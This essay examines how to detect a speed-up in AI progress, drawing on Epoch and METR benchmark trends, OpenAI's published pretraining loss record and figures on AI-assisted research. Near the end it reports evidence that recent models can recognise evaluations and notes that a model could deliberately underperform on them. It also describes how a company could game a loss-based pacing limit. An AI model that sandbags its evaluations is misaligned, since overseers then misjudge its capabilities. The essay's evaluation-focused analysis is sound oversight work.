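Epoch's data are also compatible with a speed-up at Anthropic. The company's best public score rose from 134.3 in October 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. It then reached 162.5 in June 2026, a pace of about 22 points a year. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, a ratio close to METR's, though both rates are rough because they are based on only three models. Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI for much of this time, so its faster progress hardly changed the overall record.

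In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist makes the same comparison company by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. METR thinks most of Anthropic's acceleration is probably due to AI doing AI research. The difference matters because a new training method might give a single boost, while automated research could keep speeding up progress.

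METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle this. The two measurements cover different models, so they don't really contradict each other, but the public can check only one of them.

### The record OpenAI published in November

Before reinforcement learning comes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

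L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) on November 22, 2026. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss figures below come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). The last column is e⁻ᴸ, where L is the loss. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, this is a kind of average of the probability the model gave to the right token.

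| Model or level | Loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same pretraining loss. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that loss fell by 0.022 a year before that month and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five months at the new pace, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

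Outsiders therefore learned of the change about nine months after it began. OpenAI had an advantage beyond those nine months because it could measure each model before release, but even OpenAI needed several models to distinguish a new trend from one good result.

There were clues that pretraining was improving. The LessWrong commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI was widely known to have struggled with pretraining for two years, and that its president had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this view, the jump happened because OpenAI was catching up, and AI need not have sped up the research. That is plausible, but the clues had not persuaded everyone. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the disclosure as rare evidence from a closed lab that pretraining was improving.

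Neither of the standard indicators, Epoch's index and METR's own capability index, shows a change in trend at that point, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). On December 5, three METR researchers suggested that this is because models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, a skill that raises benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes.

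Loss had already failed to reflect an earlier jump in capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. He published the company's loss curve alongside this explanation.

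The American missile warning system reduced false alerts by checking whether satellites and radars agreed. An AI monitoring network that required loss and benchmark scores to show the same change would have missed the 2024 and 2026 jumps. For AI, it seems better to investigate when either measure departs from its trend and accept more false alerts.

Part of the 2026 bend may not be real. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its code sample is small. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens, which may affect comparisons with its oldest models. Mowshowitz reports these concerns in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, but doubts that the bend is an artifact. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly, which makes it less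 likely that the bend is purely an artifact.

### AI doing the research

Companies also publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had about as much time. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated in the system card, or safety document, for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI was speeding up progress at least 1.5-fold. He also quotes the commentator Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

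These figures could give earlier notice than benchmarks, because faster research should come before better models. But they are hard to interpret, because the comparison group has only two people and Todd's date depends on the recent trend continuing.

Writing more code also doesn't translate directly into faster research. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive (METR's *Notes*). Experiments that might check such estimates are getting harder to run. Many developers now use several agents at once, which makes it hard to time any one task, as METR (2026) found when it had to redesign its study.

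### How long a speed-up can go unnoticed

Suppose capability, measured by time horizon, has been doubling every 7 months and starts doubling every 3.5. After t months the gap between the new trend and the old one, in doublings, is

t / 3.5 − t / 7 = t / 7

If measurements are too noisy to reveal a gap of less than two doublings between actual and expected capability, the change takes 14 months to notice. By then, capability has grown 16-fold instead of the expected 4-fold.

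That assumes testers see every model immediately, but in practice they wait for access and then for the next round of tests. The table assumes that companies release models two months after they start using them, and that the average wait for a test is half the interval between tests.

| When testers measure | Gap they can detect | Average delay | Growth by then | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
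| Every 6 months, after release | 2 doublings | 19 months | 43-fold | 6.6-fold |
| Monthly, after release | 2 doublings | 16.5 months | 26-fold | 5.1-fold |
| Monthly, after release | 1 doubling | 9.5 months | 6.6-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Monthly, before release | 1 doubling | 7.5 months | 4.4-fold | 2.1-fold |

Greater precision helps most in this example. More frequent testing can provide some of it, because averaging several readings cancels part of their error, as in a seismic array. But averaging doesn't remove the errors that tests share when they use the same tasks, and companies produce a limited number of frontier models to test. Access before release saves two months here, and would save more if a company kept its best model internal for longer.

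The speed-up of 2024 took about as long to establish as the first row suggests. Epoch AI reported it in April 2026, 19 months after the first reasoning models, although METR had suspected a change much earlier. One of Epoch's four measures still showed no acceleration. That measure used a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

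Epoch's current index should detect a change in pace faster. In late August 2026, the upper edge of its prediction range was about 5.5 points above the trend. If the pace doubled, the record score would rise above the old trend by about 1.2 points a month and cross that edge in roughly five months. Even if the pace stayed the same, about one reading in twenty would be above the edge, so analysts would probably want a second high reading.

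### What testers depend on

Measuring capabilities can detect improvements that need no new chips, a large advantage over watching data centers. It is already under way and requires no new laws or devices. METR, which relies on donations, and Epoch publish results that other researchers can reanalyze. Much of the testing requires only ordinary access to public models.

The weak point of independent evaluation is that companies control access to everything that isn't public, and permission to test a model doesn't necessarily include access to its training record. METR tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk report in early 2026 because the companies agreed. It worked with OpenAI's models at about the time the loss trend changed, but it analyzed that trend only after OpenAI published the numbers.

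Companies also choose what to publish and when. Pachocki acknowledged that the loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and another company might have kept them secret for that reason. METR's agreement with Anthropic handles such omissions fairly well. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could tell readers that information had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. Readers know what kind of evidence is missing, though they still have to take METR's word for how it affects the conclusions.

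Measurements may become less reliable if governments start acting on them. Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but shows how a company could cheat. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, making its loss infinite. Auditors would easily spot this, but there are probably subtler tricks, so they would need to inspect the training data and methods. Larsen and his colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared data set, which would also let outsiders compare companies.

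The models themselves may also make measurement less reliable. METR's *Notes* describes a November 2026 experiment in which recent models were increasingly able to tell tests of their values from tests of their abilities, often because something in the setup looked fake. A model that can recognize a test could, in principle, deliberately do badly on it.

Testers can also measure only the abilities they have thought to test, much as BioWatch detects only the germs on its list. An index of many benchmarks is broader than BioWatch's list of five germs, and general progress tends to raise most scores together, but an unexpected ability in one field might barely move the average. Forecasts are little help in deciding what to test next. A METR researcher made predictions for 2026 on January 14 and wrote in Planned Obsolescence the following month that those for software engineering already felt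 "much too conservative."
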